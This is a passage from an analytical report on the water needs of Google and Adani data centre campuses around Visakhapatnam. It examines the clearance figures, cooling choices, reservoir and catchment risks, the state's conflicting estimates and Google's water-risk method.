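The figures may also cover only part of what the companies plan to build. The News Minute's report on the Tarluvada clearance mentions "Phase-I", and the clearances for the Tarluvada and Rambilli parks each cover about 149,000 square metres of built-up area. If later phases add buildings and staff, the campuses will need more than 692 KLD.

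### Less than an Olympic swimming pool

PTI and The New Indian Express both compare the campuses' water use with an Olympic swimming pool, but neither gives a time period. Based on the applications, the campuses would use 692 KLD, enough to fill a pool of 2.5 million litres every 3.6 days, or about 101 a year.

PTI's claim therefore fits the applications if it means a pool a day, since the companies asked for 28 per cent of that. If it means a pool a year, they asked for about a hundred times as much. Actual use could be well below the 101 pools a year requested, because the companies may have applied for their peak demand and gardens need little water in the monsoon. But even a quarter of the requested amount would fill about 25 pools a year.

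A pool a year, or about 6.8 KLD across the three sites, is also too little for the staff. India's National Building Code allows 45 litres a day for each office worker, of which about 20 are for flushing toilets. The companies expect 1,225 permanent jobs at Tarluvada and Rambilli alone. Even if recycled water supplied all the flushing, these workers would need about 31 KLD of freshwater, or 4.5 pools a year, not counting any water for plants.

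The daily reading is therefore much more likely to be right. Many readers probably took the comparison as a yearly or permanent total, because few people would consider a swimming pool a day a small amount of water. PTI's source could have avoided the confusion by giving the volume in litres a day.

### Staff, gardens and the other 20 per cent

Human Rights Forum's *Suspend Environmental Clearances to Hyperscale Data Parks* lists 650 permanent positions at Rambilli and 575 at Tarluvada. At the norm of 45 litres a day each, these workers would need about 55 KLD. The companies asked for 446 KLD of freshwater, or 364 litres a day for each permanent job, eight times the norm.

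Some of the gap is probably due to people without permanent jobs at the sites, such as contract guards, cleaners, gardeners and visiting technicians. The wastewater figure gives a rough idea of how many people the designers planned for. Indian engineers commonly assume that 80 per cent of the water supplied to a building becomes sewage, so 172 KLD of wastewater would come from about 215 KLD of water, enough for nearly 4,800 people at the norm. The companies either expect about four times as many people on site as there are permanent jobs or have allowed a generous margin.

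Even if all the wastewater started as freshwater, at least 274 of the 446 KLD of freshwater would never reach a drain. Gardens are the obvious place for it to go, and they could easily use that much. Grass on this coast might need 5 litres per square metre on a dry day, so 274 KLD would water about 5.5 hectares, or 3 per cent of the land at the two sites.

This is broadly consistent with the 80 per cent that PTI's sources assigned to landscaping, kitchens and worker facilities. The unexplained 20 per cent would be about 138 KLD. The operator might use it to wash dust and sea salt off the cooling coils, top up the closed loops, humidify the server rooms in dry weather or test the fire systems. It could not provide much evaporative cooling, because evaporating all 138 KLD would remove an average of under 4 MW of heat from sites that would draw about 2,138 MW.

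The 20 per cent figure does not quite fit the Adavivaram application. According to Human Rights Forum, the company listed all 307 KLD there for domestic use, flushing and gardening, which leaves none for equipment. Either the other two sites would use more than 20 per cent of their freshwater for equipment, or PTI's sources were using a newer plan.

Data centre staff can need very little water. Amazon's permit for its data centre in Thane allows 10 KLD for staff needs. The Vizag sites are not closely comparable, because they are probably larger and have extensive grounds. But if landscaping does account for most of the freshwater, the companies could cut their use substantially by planting species that need little watering.

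### Sewage treatment and "zero discharge"

A sewage treatment plant for a site like this usually works in four steps. Screens remove solids, then bacteria in aerated tanks digest most of the organic matter. The bacteria and remaining solids settle out as sludge, or a membrane filters them out. Finally, the operator filters the water again and disinfects it. The treated water is unsuitable for drinking but clean enough for toilets and gardens, if the building has a second set of pipes to keep it separate from the drinking water.

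Under the zero-discharge policy that PTI reported, no treated sewage would leave the site, but the site would still consume nearly all the freshwater it takes in. Water used to flush toilets can be treated and reused, but water used on the gardens evaporates or soaks into the ground.

The campuses seem able to reuse more water than the applications allow for. Tarluvada and Rambilli would produce 172 KLD of wastewater, but the companies count only 55 KLD of recycled water towards their needs. If treated sewage also replaced freshwater in the gardens, the other 117 KLD could reduce the freshwater requirement from 446 KLD to about 329 KLD, or slightly more after treatment losses. The companies may instead intend to water additional land with the treated sewage, which would satisfy the zero-discharge policy without saving any freshwater.

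Zero discharge is hardest to achieve during the monsoon. The campuses still produce sewage when the gardens are too wet to need watering, and toilet flushing can use only part of the treated water. Storing 117 KLD for 30 wet days would take 3.5 million litres of tank space. Without that storage, the operator would have to send the water elsewhere or spread it on saturated ground, where it could run off. At Adavivaram-Mudasarlova, the runoff could reach the reservoir beside the site. PTI's sources pledged that no treated wastewater would enter the reservoir, but they did not mention storage.

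It is also unclear where the wastewater would be treated. PTI described a plant on site, but The News Minute reported that wastewater from Tarluvada and Rambilli would go to sewage treatment plants or "Common Effluent Treatment Plants". A common effluent plant normally serves several factories, so using one would probably mean sending the wastewater off site and piping the treated water back.

The zero-discharge policy does not cover the water in the closed cooling loops. Operators add corrosion inhibitors, biocides and sometimes glycol to this water, so when they drain a loop for repairs, they have to treat the water separately or have a contractor remove it. The volumes should be small, but this wastewater would do the most harm in a drinking-water reservoir.

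### Water for construction and for filling the loops

The published accounts of the three applications include no figure for water use during construction. Builders need water to mix concrete, keep it damp while it hardens, suppress dust and supply their workers.

Mixing the concrete would not take very much water, by a rough calculation. The applications list about 421,000 square metres of built-up area across the three sites. If each square metre takes half a cubic metre of concrete, and each cubic metre of concrete takes 180 litres of water, the total is about 38 million litres. The finished campuses would use that much in 55 days at the requested rate. Curing and dust suppression could easily take more water than the mixing, especially on hundreds of acres of cleared land in a dry season.

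Construction workers could need more water than the concrete. At the household norm of 135 litres per person a day, a camp of 5,000 labourers would use 675 KLD, nearly as much as the three finished campuses. Labour camps often provide less than the norm, and some workers may live at home and already use water there. Still, the campuses could plausibly use as much freshwater during the two years of construction as in a normal year or two of operation. PTI's swimming pool comparison presumably leaves out the water used in construction.

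Filling the closed cooling loops is another one-off use of water. Masanet estimates that this takes 0.5 to 1.5 million litres for each 100 MW of computing. At a PUE of 1.3, the sites' stated power demand could support roughly 1,640 MW of computing, so the loops would need 8 to 25 million litres, or about three to ten Olympic pools. The operator would fill the loops in stages as each building opened.

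### The objection that 307 KLD is implausible

The most serious challenge to these figures is in Human Rights Forum's letter of 19 May. It says the management plan for the 512 MW site at Adavivaram-Mudasarlova "describes no cooling system at all" and mentions only LED lighting under an item where one might expect cooling to appear. The group called 307 KLD "implausible by orders of magnitude" for such a facility. It argued that the company had either left out the cooling load and its effects on water, power and heat, or described the project inconsistently, and that in either case the committee could not properly appraise the plan.

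The group's claim about evaporative cooling holds under all the usual estimates, including the state government's own, reported in Telangana Today's *Andhra govt allays fears over data centres affecting water supply to Vizag* (2026). The table scales each estimate to 512 MW.

| Basis of the estimate | Water for 512 MW | Multiple of 307 KLD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooling towers removing all the heat, at five cycles of concentration | 22.7 MLD | 74 |
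| The state's 3 TMC a year for 6.5 GW | 18.3 MLD | 60 |
| Stop Dirty Data Centers' one litre per kilowatt-hour | 12.3 MLD | 40 |
| Dry coils | 0 | 0 |

*Calculated for continuous running at full power. The last row is for cooling only.*

With dry coils, the objection about water no longer holds, and 307 KLD is a generous allowance for staff and gardens. Other critics also seem to have assumed water cooling. Sarma called a 1 GW data centre a "water guzzler" in his complaint, and The Free Press Journal's *How can Andhra provide millions of gallons a day* takes its title from his question about the supply. The companies asked for about 0.18 million US gallons a day for all three sites.

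The objection was still reasonable in May. Google did not publicly mention air cooling until August, and the management plan gave the group no reason to assume it. A reader of the plan could not tell whether the data centre would be dry-cooled or whether it would be water-cooled and the company had left out the cooling water. Google's later statements make dry cooling the much more likely explanation, but they are not part of the plan and may not bind the companies that hold the clearances.

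The size of the water connection would provide an independent check on the stated demand. That demand, 246 KLD, is less than 3 litres a second, which a pipe about 6 centimetres wide can carry at one metre a second. Cooling towers for 512 MW would need about 260 litres a second and a pipe nearly 60 centimetres wide. Engineers allow for firefighting and peak demand, so a somewhat larger pipe would be weak evidence of water cooling. But a pipe ten times as wide as the stated demand requires would be good evidence that someone expected to use water for cooling, at that site or at others on the same line.

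Human Rights Forum also complained that the committee had no description of the cooling system from which to judge its electricity use and heat. Air cooling does not resolve this complaint, and in some ways strengthens it. On a hot day, dry coils at a 512 MW site would need roughly 11 MW more electricity than cooling towers if the company builds a hybrid system, or 53 MW more if it uses chillers throughout. The fans would have to move about 42 tonnes of air a second, and their noise would depend on their number, size and speed. The plan apparently contains none of these details, which an appraisal needs.

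The area over which the site would release its heat is uncertain. Human Rights Forum noticed that the application gives the development footprint as 119.4 acres in one place and refers to an allotment of about 160 acres in another. 512 MW of heat would average about 1,060 watts per square metre over the smaller area, slightly more than strong midday sunshine, and about 790 over the larger one.

The omission may be because the authorities classified the project as building and construction, a category in which the size of the building matters more than the machinery inside. Bolisetty Satyanarayana, who has petitioned the Andhra Pradesh High Court against the project, argues that the clearance covers only the construction of the building and not the operation of a data centre, according to The News Minute's *Andhra HC tells state govt to ensure all clearances*. If so, 307 KLD could be an accurate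 figure for the building's occupants and gardens but leave out any water the computers need.

The same gap is now before the National Green Tribunal, India's environmental court. Boddu Ganga Rao, a former city councillor, has appealed against the June clearance for Adavivaram-Mudasarlova. He claims that the appraisal did not adequately consider the project's electricity and water needs or its noise in nearby residential areas, according to Thyagarajan's *NGT seeks Centre's response to plea against clearance*. If the campus is air-cooled, his case on electricity and noise is stronger than his case on how much water it would use.

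## Visakhapatnam's water supply and the reservoir beside the site

Visakhapatnam gets most of its water from the Yeleru reservoir, which lies well to the south-west and feeds the city through a long canal. The Raiwada and Thatipudi reservoirs provide much of the rest. Small amounts come from the Meghadrigedda, Gambheeram and Mudasarlova reservoirs and from wells along the Gosthani river. *జలాశయాలు వెలవెల* (2026), a report in the Telugu-language daily Andhrajyothy, puts the city's drinking-water need at 90 million gallons a day, with up to another 40 million for industry. India uses the imperial gallon, so these are about 409 and 182 million litres a day (MLD).

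The state government told Reuters, in a report republished by AsiaOne, that the city receives 410 MLD and needs 480. Andhrajyothy's figure for the city's need is almost the same as the government's figure for its supply. The two sources probably agree on the supply and differ on how much more people would use if they could.

Averaged over 2.5 million people, 410 MLD is 164 litres each a day, above the planners' norm of 135, but less than that reaches the taps. In a filing from around 2021 on the National Green Tribunal's website, the city corporation reported drawing about 291 MLD for domestic use, or 127 litres a day for each of 2.3 million residents, but supplying each with 105 litres. Leaks are the most likely reason for the difference. Uneven distribution leaves neighbourhoods at the end of the pipes with even less.

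Ketan Garg, the city's municipal commissioner, expects demand for water to rise from about 400 MLD to 726 MLD by 2040, according to The Water Digest's *GVMC projects Vizag's water requirement may rise to 726 MLD by 2040*. He named the Google data centre, a new airport, a pharmaceutical park and about 750,000 new homes among the causes. If the three campuses use the volumes in the companies' applications, they would account for about 0.2 per cent of that growth.

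### The failed monsoon of 2026

The monsoon normally refills the reservoirs from June. In 2026 an El Niño, a warming of the Pacific that often weakens Indian rains, left them short of water. The table shows how far each reservoir stood above its minimum level in late July, as a share of the distance from minimum to full.

| Reservoir | July 2025 | July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yeleru | 38% | 23% |
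| Raiwada | 84% | 53% |
| Thatipudi | 87% | 77% |
| Meghadrigedda | 35% | 35% |
| Gambheeram | 34% | 34% |
| Mudasarlova | 35% | 18% |

*Calculated from the levels in Andhrajyothy. These are shares of depth. Reservoirs are wider at the top, so the shares of usable water were smaller.*

Officials told the newspaper that another dry month would bring the Yeleru, Raiwada and Thatipudi reservoirs down to dead storage, where the water is too low to draw off normally. That was plausible for Yeleru, which had about three metres left, but less so for Thatipudi, which was 35 feet above its minimum.

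Yeleru then stopped supplying the city for at least 15 days while engineers repaired its gates. The city pumped water from the Godavari river instead, but electrical faults interrupted the pumping, according to Andhrajyothy's *నీటి ఎద్దడి* (2026). By early August some areas had water only every two or three days. Andhrajyothy's *నీటి టాంకర్ల దోపిడీ* (2026) reported that the price of a 6,000-litre tanker around one neighbourhood had risen from 1,500 to 5,000 rupees.

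Groundwater was a limited fallback. Andhrajyothy's *నగరంలో నీటి ఎద్దడి* (2026) reported that many apartment blocks depend on their own borewells, and that by June enough of these had dried up that some blocks were limiting residents to an hour and a half of water a day. Mongabay India reported that Visakhapatnam district had 2.12 TMC (about 60 billion litres) of available groundwater on 1 April, the least of any district in the state.

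Chief Minister Chandrababu Naidu complained in August that people were linking falling water levels to data centres whose construction had not begun, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Some People Indulging in Unnecessary Misinformation against Data Centres* (2026). Reuters had seen earthmovers at work at Tarluvada on 3 August, so construction had begun, but Naidu was right that the data centres had not caused the shortage. It came from the weather, the gate repairs and a water supply with no spare capacity, and would have happened without Google. Any large new user would have to get through years with shortages like this.

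### The campuses' share of the supply

The freshwater in the three applications, 692 KLD, is about 0.17 per cent of what the city receives. Cooling towers would have made that share much larger.

| Demand | MLD | Share of the city's 410 MLD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Freshwater requested for the three campuses | 0.69 | 0.17% |
| Two existing IT campuses | 6.2 | 1.5% |
| The city's shortfall | 70 | 17% |
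| Cooling towers for the campuses' stated 2,138 MW | 95 | 23% |
| The state's 3 TMC a year for 6.5 GW | 233 | 57% |

*The cooling-tower row assumes five cycles of concentration, constant full power and all heat leaving by evaporation.*

*Vizag IT Hub Faces Water Stress, Firms Urged to Conserve* (Aruna, 2026) gives the figure for the IT campuses. Their water use has risen from about 4.5 MLD three or four years ago, and that increase is more than twice the amount the three data centre campuses have requested.

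Dry cooling the campuses would avoid a water demand larger than the city's shortfall. This is the strongest argument for air cooling in Visakhapatnam, and it holds even if the assumptions are badly wrong. At half power, cooling towers would still need nearly 50 million litres a day.

An amount of water that is small compared with the city's supply can still be large for a village. Tarluvada and Rambilli account for 446 of the 692 KLD, and both lie outside the city. India's rural water programme aims for 55 litres per person a day, so 446 KLD would meet that target for about 8,100 people. Whether villagers would notice the loss depends on which scheme the water comes from.

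### Three accounts of where the water would come from

There are three accounts of where the data centres' water will come from. The clearances described by The News Minute name the rural water department, while a PTI report carried by The New Indian Express mentions dedicated industrial connections. State ministers say that data centres will use the industrial share of water from Polavaram, a large dam and canal project on the Godavari.

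PTI's version is compatible with either of the others because it describes a pipe but not the source of its water. The other two are harder to reconcile. The rural department may be meant to supply the sites until Polavaram water arrives, as the companies had to name a source in April 2026, before Polavaram was finished. Or the department may only be meant to run the local pipes. The state has promised not to use rural water, but it has not explained why the clearances name a rural department.

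Human Rights Forum has filed three cases at the National Green Tribunal, arguing that the state did not properly assess the effect of drawing on a rural drinking-water scheme. An amended clearance naming a different source would remove most of that complaint. Until there is one, the clearances are better evidence of the water source than the ministers' statements, because the companies are building under them.

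No official account of the project's water covers the construction period. Builders are using water now, and Polavaram cannot have been the source when they started levelling the ground.

### Whether a separate pipe prevents competition

Nara Lokesh, the state's IT minister, told the assembly in August that the water would not come from the city's existing system. The South First quoted him as saying that the state would bring additional water from Polavaram "through dedicated pipelines". He added that nearly 3,000 TMC of Godavari water flows into the sea each year.

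Human Rights Forum replied two days later that this was "to confuse the plumbing with the politics of water". It argued that water the state gives to one user is unavailable to others, whichever pipe carries it. The group asked how much of the Polavaram allocation the state had formally earmarked for data centres, what priority the centres would have over farms and households, how much water there would be in a drought year, and who would pay for the pipes. It also objected that water reaching the sea is not automatically free for industry. This last point has force because most of the Godavari's flow comes during the monsoon, while the city is shortest of water before it, so the river's yearly total helps in May only if someone has stored the water.

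Events in Vizag support the group's general point that separate pipes do not mean separate water. Households and factories already have separate connections, but both depend on Yeleru. When Yeleru failed in July, the authorities announced that they were stopping water to industry to make up the city's shortfall. In an earlier shortage they cut industrial supplies by 25 per cent, as The Hans India (2019) reported.

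Residents can also take some reassurance from these episodes, because households came first both times, but they might not get the same priority over data centres. Green Visakha, a local non-profit, told Reuters that it was worried about a government promise of "guaranteed" water for 20 years. A factory can stop for a fortnight, but a data centre that relies on cooling towers has to shut down most of its computers if the water stops, so its owner would fight hard against any cut. An air-cooled campus needs so little water that cutting off its supply would save almost none, and its operator could bring in water for the toilets by tanker.

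The state's best argument is that Polavaram would increase the city's total water supply. KS Viswanathan, the state's information director, told The News Minute that it would bring the city about 25 TMC a year, including 6 TMC for industry. 25 TMC a year is about 1,940 MLD, nearly five times the present supply. If that much water arrives, Vizag could meet Garg's forecast for 2040 and also supply water-cooled data centres. The disagreement is then mostly about whether and when the water will arrive.

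Viswanathan gave March 2027 as the commissioning date and said data centres would start up from 2028. According to Deccan Chronicle, Lokesh said in August that the canal would supply the city by gravity within 18 months, which could mean as late as February 2028. Polavaram is already decades behind schedule. Human Rights Forum points to another Godavari scheme for the same region, which was sanctioned in 2009 and had made 0.27 per cent physical progress according to the state's own survey for 2024–25.

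The state opened Polavaram's Left Main Canal around the end of August 2026. According to Deccan Chronicle's *High-Rise Buildings To Breathe Easy With Godavari Water*, the canal was expected to bring 110 million gallons a day, about 500 MLD, this year. The article mixes up litres and gallons elsewhere and gives the same figure for what the city already receives, so it is unclear how much of this water would be extra. A builders' association quoted in the article still called extending the Godavari network to Visakhapatnam the next priority. In late November, CNA's *India's Visakhapatnam looks to Singapore for ideas to tackle water shortages* (2026) still described the city's supplies as strained.

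Desalination would come closer to a separate supply, because it would not use fresh water that others need. The city corporation has proposed a plant at Appikonda on the coast, according to Andhrajyothy's *నీటి భద్రతకు ప్రణాళిక* (2026), and the state says that Reliance will build one for its own data centres. Modern plants use roughly 3.5 kilowatt-hours per thousand litres, so desalinating the 44 MLD that cooling towers need for a gigawatt of heat would take about 6.5 MW. That is less than the extra electricity for dry cooling, even in the hybrid design. The drawbacks are the cost of the plant, the salty waste it returns to the sea and the need for a pipeline to an inland site like Tarluvada.

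### The state's estimates, from 1 TMC to 5

Between June and October 2026, officials and the ruling Telugu Desam Party (TDP) gave at least five different figures for how much water the data centres around Vizag would need each year.

| Date | Speaker | TMC a year | MLD | MLD per GW |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 June | Lokesh | 1 | 78 | 12 |
| 12 August | Naidu | 3.5 | 272 | 42 |
| 19 August | Lokesh | 3 | 233 | 36 |
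| September | Viswanathan, if all use water cooling | 3.25 | 252 | 39 |
| October | TDP spokesman | 3.5 | 272 | 42 |

*The last column assumes 6.5 GW throughout. Naidu's figure is from Human Rights Forum and the TDP's from The Pioneer.*

Naidu also reportedly said that five of the proposed data centres would need a total of 5 TMC. If each were 1 GW, that would be 78 MLD per gigawatt, which is more than cooling towers should need at any reasonable operating setting.

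The estimates of 3 to 3.5 TMC are reasonable for evaporative cooling but far too high for air cooling. Lokesh's August figure matches the evaporation from a gigawatt of heat, excluding blowdown. His figure of 1 TMC fits neither cooling method. It would be about right if two-thirds of the heat left without evaporation, but he gave no such explanation.

It is also odd that the estimate rose after Google promised air cooling on 6 August. Within two weeks, Naidu and Lokesh had both given figures at least three times the one from June. Most likely, someone in government replaced a guess with a proper calculation for water-cooled data centres and did not exclude Google. Lokesh did say that newer cooling would reduce his figure.

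Viswanathan's September estimate of about 2 TMC, which excludes Google and Reliance, came closest to reconciling the figures. He started from 3.25 TMC for 6.5 GW, or half a TMC per gigawatt. Subtracting 1 GW for Google and the 1.5 GW that Stop Dirty Data Centers lists for Reliance leaves 4 GW, which would need 2 TMC at that rate.

The state therefore seems to count Google's campuses as 1 GW, though they total about 2.5 GW on the campaign's list. If all 2.5 GW are inside the 6.5 GW ceiling and air-cooled, the other operators would need only about 1.25 TMC. The remaining 0.75 TMC, about 59 MLD, would be set aside for Google and Adani buildings that are not supposed to evaporate water. That is 85 times what the companies have requested for all three sites. This is an inference from round numbers, and the state may have reached 2 TMC in some other way.

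Most of the allocation, then, is probably for other operators, such as ReNew, which plans a 1 GW site at Makavarapalem. Some of it may be a reserve, intended or not. The allocation is not evidence that Google secretly plans to use cooling towers. But a generous allocation would make it easier for an operator to add evaporative equipment later, and the TDP was still citing 3.5 TMC in October, a month after the state's own office had lowered its figure to 2 TMC. A list of allotments by company would settle the question, but the state has not published one.

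Figures for the Polavaram share also vary. In June, The News Minute gave 23.44 TMC for Visakhapatnam's industry and drinking water together. Viswanathan said about 25 TMC in September. The TDP's statement in The Pioneer gave 28.44 TMC, with 12 for drinking water and 7.44 for irrigation and industry, which leaves 9 TMC unaccounted for.

Whichever total is correct, data centres would take a large part of the industrial share. Three TMC is half of Viswanathan's 6, and 3.5 is nearly half of the TDP's 7.44, which is also supposed to supply farmers. Competition with other industries and irrigation may be a greater concern than competition with the city's households.

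### The comparison with a thermal power station

Lokesh said in June that a 1 GW thermal plant consumes seven times as much water as a 1 GW data centre, and in August he raised the figure to nearly ten times.

The June ratio was roughly consistent with his other figures. One TMC for 6.5 GW is 12 MLD per gigawatt, and a 1 GW coal plant running all day at the legal limit for older plants consumes 84 MLD, seven times as much. By August his estimate for data centres had tripled, which should have lowered the ratio to a little over two, but his ratio rose.

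The August claim is consistent with the August estimate only if a coal plant consumes about 360 MLD per gigawatt, or 15 litres per kilowatt-hour, which is more than four times the Indian limits. With the old figure of 12 MLD, a ratio of ten would require only 5 litres per kilowatt-hour, which a wasteful plant might well use. Lokesh may have updated only one side of the comparison.

At the volumes in the applications for Google's campuses, the ratio would be a couple of hundred.

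### Building beside the Mudasarlova reservoir

The smallest of the three campuses, at Adavivaram-Mudasarlova, is about 120 metres from the Mudasarlova reservoir. According to Human Rights Forum, the site lies in an area tied to the reservoir's catchment, the land whose rain drains into it. Whatever cooling method it uses, the campus could reduce or pollute the water flowing into the reservoir, even if it takes none out.

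The site covers 165 acres, and Vizag gets about a metre of rain in a normal year, so roughly 670 million litres fall on it. That is more than seven times the freshwater the company has requested for the campus each year. Even before construction, some of this rain would have soaked away or been taken up by plants before reaching the reservoir. But the builders' decisions about drainage could easily affect more water than their decisions about toilets and lawns.

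E. A. S. Sarma, the retired civil servant who has challenged the clearances, warned at a public meeting in September that the campus was likely to block streams running down to the reservoir from the Simhachalam and Kambalakonda hills. Whether it does depends on the design, since culverts and diversion channels can carry a stream through or around a building site. Roofs and roads also shed more rain than forest soil, so the reservoir could receive more water in total, though in sudden bursts after storms, unless the drains led elsewhere and it lost that water. Less rain would soak into the ground, which would weaken the slow seepage that keeps streams running between rains.

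Silt is the more immediate risk. Rain washes loose soil off cleared slopes, and the soil settles in still water, where it takes up storage and makes the water harder to treat. Human Rights Forum says that levelling and tree felling had begun by February 2026, four months before the clearance of 10 June. One centimetre of soil washed from the whole site into the reservoir would displace about 6.7 million litres of storage. The failed monsoon has probably delayed any such runoff, because very little rain had fallen by mid-September.

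Once the campus opens, fuel leaks would replace silt as the main concern. The other two sites plan more than 350 diesel generators in total, and a 512 MW data centre will need many too. A leaking tank 120 metres uphill or upstream of drinking water is much more serious than the same leak in an industrial estate. Bunds around the tanks and oil separators in the drains are standard precautions, but someone has to require and check them.

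According to Human Rights Forum, the clearance does not cover drainage, runoff or groundwater recharge. The group argues convincingly that the appraisal was incomplete unless the site's position in the catchment does not matter, in which case the authority could have explained why. Thyagarajan reported that a resident's appeal now before the green tribunal also alleges a threat to the reservoir.

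The only promise that bears directly on the problem is from Google's Alexander Smith, who spoke of erosion and runoff controls during construction. He gave no details of where the streams would go or what would protect the reservoir afterwards. The pledge about treated wastewater concerns a different matter, as does the state's statement to Reuters that the data centres would not use the reservoir's water. The state also told the Andhra Pradesh High Court that it was taking every step to ensure that construction would not harm the environment, according to Pratap's *Google-Adani data centre will not affect environment*.

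Campaigners call the reservoir an important source of drinking water, while Andhrajyothy lists it among those that supply only small amounts. In July its water level was about three feet above the minimum, half the margin of a year earlier, and by September it had nearly dried up. The earthworks are unlikely to be the main reason, because the levels at Raiwada and Yeleru, far from the site, also fell sharply. The reservoir faced other threats before the data centre. The Hans India's *Greens see red over neglect of Mudasarlova Reservoir* reports complaints that the government has been giving reservoir land to various departments.

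Mudasarlova may become more important, though. Deccan Chronicle reported that the city has announced a plan to pump water from another reservoir to a hilltop and let it run 15 kilometres by gravity to Mudasarlova, to supply Madhurawada and other northern districts that are short of water. Mudasarlova would then hold water from well beyond its own catchment, and silt or a fuel spill there would affect many more people than it would now.

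The larger Tarluvada site has a similar problem. Human Rights Forum says builders there are cutting into a forested hill whose streams feed the Gambheeram reservoir, another of the city's small sources. The reservoir's level was the same in July 2026 as a year earlier, so no loss was visible by then. But with so little rain, the streams would have carried little water or silt anyway.

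## How Google chooses cooling and counts replenished water

Google cools roughly two-thirds of its data centres by evaporating water, according to Ben Townsend, its head of infrastructure and sustainability, in Axios' *Google pushes water standards amid data center backlash* (2026). The other third use air cooling or non-conventional sources such as recycled water. Google prefers evaporation where water is plentiful because it saves electricity. Bikash Koley, the company's vice president of global infrastructure, told Axios that air cooling takes 10 per cent more energy on average and roughly twice that on a hot day.

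Koley's average increase of 10 per cent is close to the estimate for air cooling in Visakhapatnam if chillers removed all the heat, and five times the estimate for a hybrid with dry coolers. The average covers many climates, so it is only weak evidence that Google's existing air-cooled sites run compressors much of the time. But it suggests that Google hasn't yet reduced the increase to the hybrid's level.

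### How Google judges a water source

Google published its method in December 2023. Townsend (2023), in *Responsible water use*, describes two steps. The first, which Google calls "responsible use", tests whether the local source can support another large user. The company's watershed experts look at three things:

1. They compare current and future demand, from both the community and the proposed data centre, with the available supply. The data come from the local utility and from water district plans.
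2. They compare recent river flows and groundwater levels with those expected in a healthy watershed.
3. They check whether the local water authority has rationed water.

The experts use this to decide whether the water source is at high risk of scarcity or depletion. If it is, Google looks for another source, such as reclaimed wastewater, or another way of cooling.

The second step, "composite risk", assesses whether a utility could treat the water and deliver it to the site. It also covers residents' access to water, regulation, local sentiment and climate trends such as declining rainfall. Google says it repeats the assessment every three to five years. Townsend presents this as a way to catch new risks but does not say whether a site could go back to water cooling if the supply improved.

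Townsend's account gives no numerical threshold for high risk and no weights for the three indicators. Outsiders can look up the same data, but they cannot reproduce the verdict because it depends on the experts' judgement.

Google made the rule firmer in June 2026, in a set of commitments that Axios described as largely existing practices. The company now says it will consider water cooling only where local resources are "healthy and resilient", and will choose air cooling or recycled water where the source is at high risk. Neither description clearly covers sources at medium risk. The new wording also puts the condition of local water sources ahead of energy use. In India, coal provides most of the electricity, so the extra power for air cooling causes more pollution than it would on a cleaner grid.

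Visakhapatnam would probably count as high risk under any sensible threshold, even without the failed monsoon of 2026. The city already needs more water than it receives, often rations it and expects demand to rise steeply by 2040.

Where risk is high, the method allows recycled water as well as air cooling. Google cools a campus in Douglas County, Georgia, with treated wastewater. If sewers collected all of Vizag's household sewage, they would carry around 190 million litres a day, about twice what cooling towers at the three campuses would need. Google has not explained why it chose air over treated sewage or seawater. Distance may be one reason, since Tarluvada and Rambilli lie 30 to 50 kilometres from the city.

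### The assessment for Visakhapatnam

Alexander Smith says a water assessment shaped the choice of cooling "from the outset", which closely matches the published method. Google does not appear to have published the assessment.

Smith calls the audits independent, but Google commissioned them. Without the text of the audits, nobody outside the project can tell which water source the consultants studied, how big a data centre they assumed, or whether they examined the streams that feed the Mudasarlova reservoir. V. S. Krishna of the Human Rights Forum complained that there was "no real information available in the public domain" about where the project's water and power would come from, according to Arab News' *Local fears mount as construction begins on Google’s India AI hub*.

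The Axios story of 3 June 2026 gives some new support for Smith's timing. In it, Google officials cited a new air-cooled data centre in India, presumably the one in Vizag, as a case where checks on local water had led them to a design that uses less water. The story appeared two months before Google's promise to Reuters and more than six weeks before the protest of 19 July, in which over 100 people took part, according to Hindustan Times' *Protests in Visakhapatnam, Thane against mega data centres over water, public resources* (2026).

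It isn't conclusive, because residents began organising smaller protests around the time construction started. The April applications are still the better evidence.

### Google's total water use

Google consumed 10.9 billion US gallons (about 41 billion litres) of water in 2025, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026), which drew on the company's latest environmental report. This was 34 per cent more than in 2024 and more than double the 2021 figure. Data centres accounted for most of the increase.

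Google consumed 41 billion litres of water in 2025, or about 113 million litres a day (MLD). If the three Vizag campuses ran constantly at the 2,138 MW in their applications and released all their heat by evaporation, they would consume about 76 MLD, two-thirds of that. Google therefore has its own reason to avoid evaporative cooling there, apart from the city's water needs.

Google still takes some water from stressed watersheds despite this method. It says that 87 per cent of its freshwater withdrawals in 2025 came from sources at low or medium risk, which leaves 13 per cent from sources at high risk. Older sites and offices may explain much of that 13 per cent, since the cooling commitment applies to data centres that Google has yet to build.

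Google discloses more about water than most of its competitors. Latitude Media reported that in late 2022 Google became the only major technology company to publish water consumption for individual data centre sites, after years of being as secretive as the others. If Google publishes this data for Vizag, residents will be able to compare a year's actual use with the figures in the applications. But Adani's companies hold the clearances, and Google has not said whether it will report the campuses' water use as its own.

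### Three sites that ended up with air cooling

According to Townsend, Google's experts found during planning for the data centre in Mesa, Arizona, that the local water source was at high risk, so the company chose air cooling. The data centre was running by June 2026. Smith gives essentially the same explanation for air cooling in Vizag.

Google received initial authorisation in early 2020 for a $200 million data centre at Cerrillos, in the Chilean capital Santiago, according to Reuters' *Chile partially pulls Google data center permit, seeks tougher environmental checks* (2024). Semafor reported that the site would have used 7.6 million litres of drinking water a day during a drought, and that Google revealed this figure only after a court fight. That is 11 times the freshwater requested for all three Vizag campuses.

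Opponents challenged the approval in Santiago's environmental court in late 2020. In February 2022 Google submitted a new design with air cooling, according to BTW Media, but the case continued. On 26 February 2024 the court found that the environmental authority had poorly assessed the project's effects on the Santiago Central Aquifer (Segundo Tribunal Ambiental, 2024), and it reopened the assessment so that Google could submit new material taking climate change into account, as La Tercera (2024) reported.

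Google then withdrew the application and announced that it would start over with air cooling, according to Knobloch in *Potential environmental impact*. The mayor of Cerrillos, Lorena Facuse, rejected the redesigned project too, La Batalla reported. It is unclear whether Google has built anything there since.

Google planned Cerrillos before it published its water-risk method, so the case is not a failure of the method. The case shows that Google was willing to put a very large demand on a drought-hit aquifer as recently as 2020, and changed the design only after people objected. It also suggests that a better cooling design does not make up for a weak environmental assessment. The Chilean ruling has no legal force in India, but the people challenging the Vizag clearances make a similar complaint about the authorities' appraisal.

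In a less contentious case, Google broke ground on 2 June 2026 in Horndal, Sweden, on a data centre that will use air cooling and will not use a nearby lake, according to PPC Land. Residents had raised concerns about the lake years earlier. Local objections seem to have come before the design here too, though Google may well have reached the same design by its own method.

### The pledge to replenish 120 per cent

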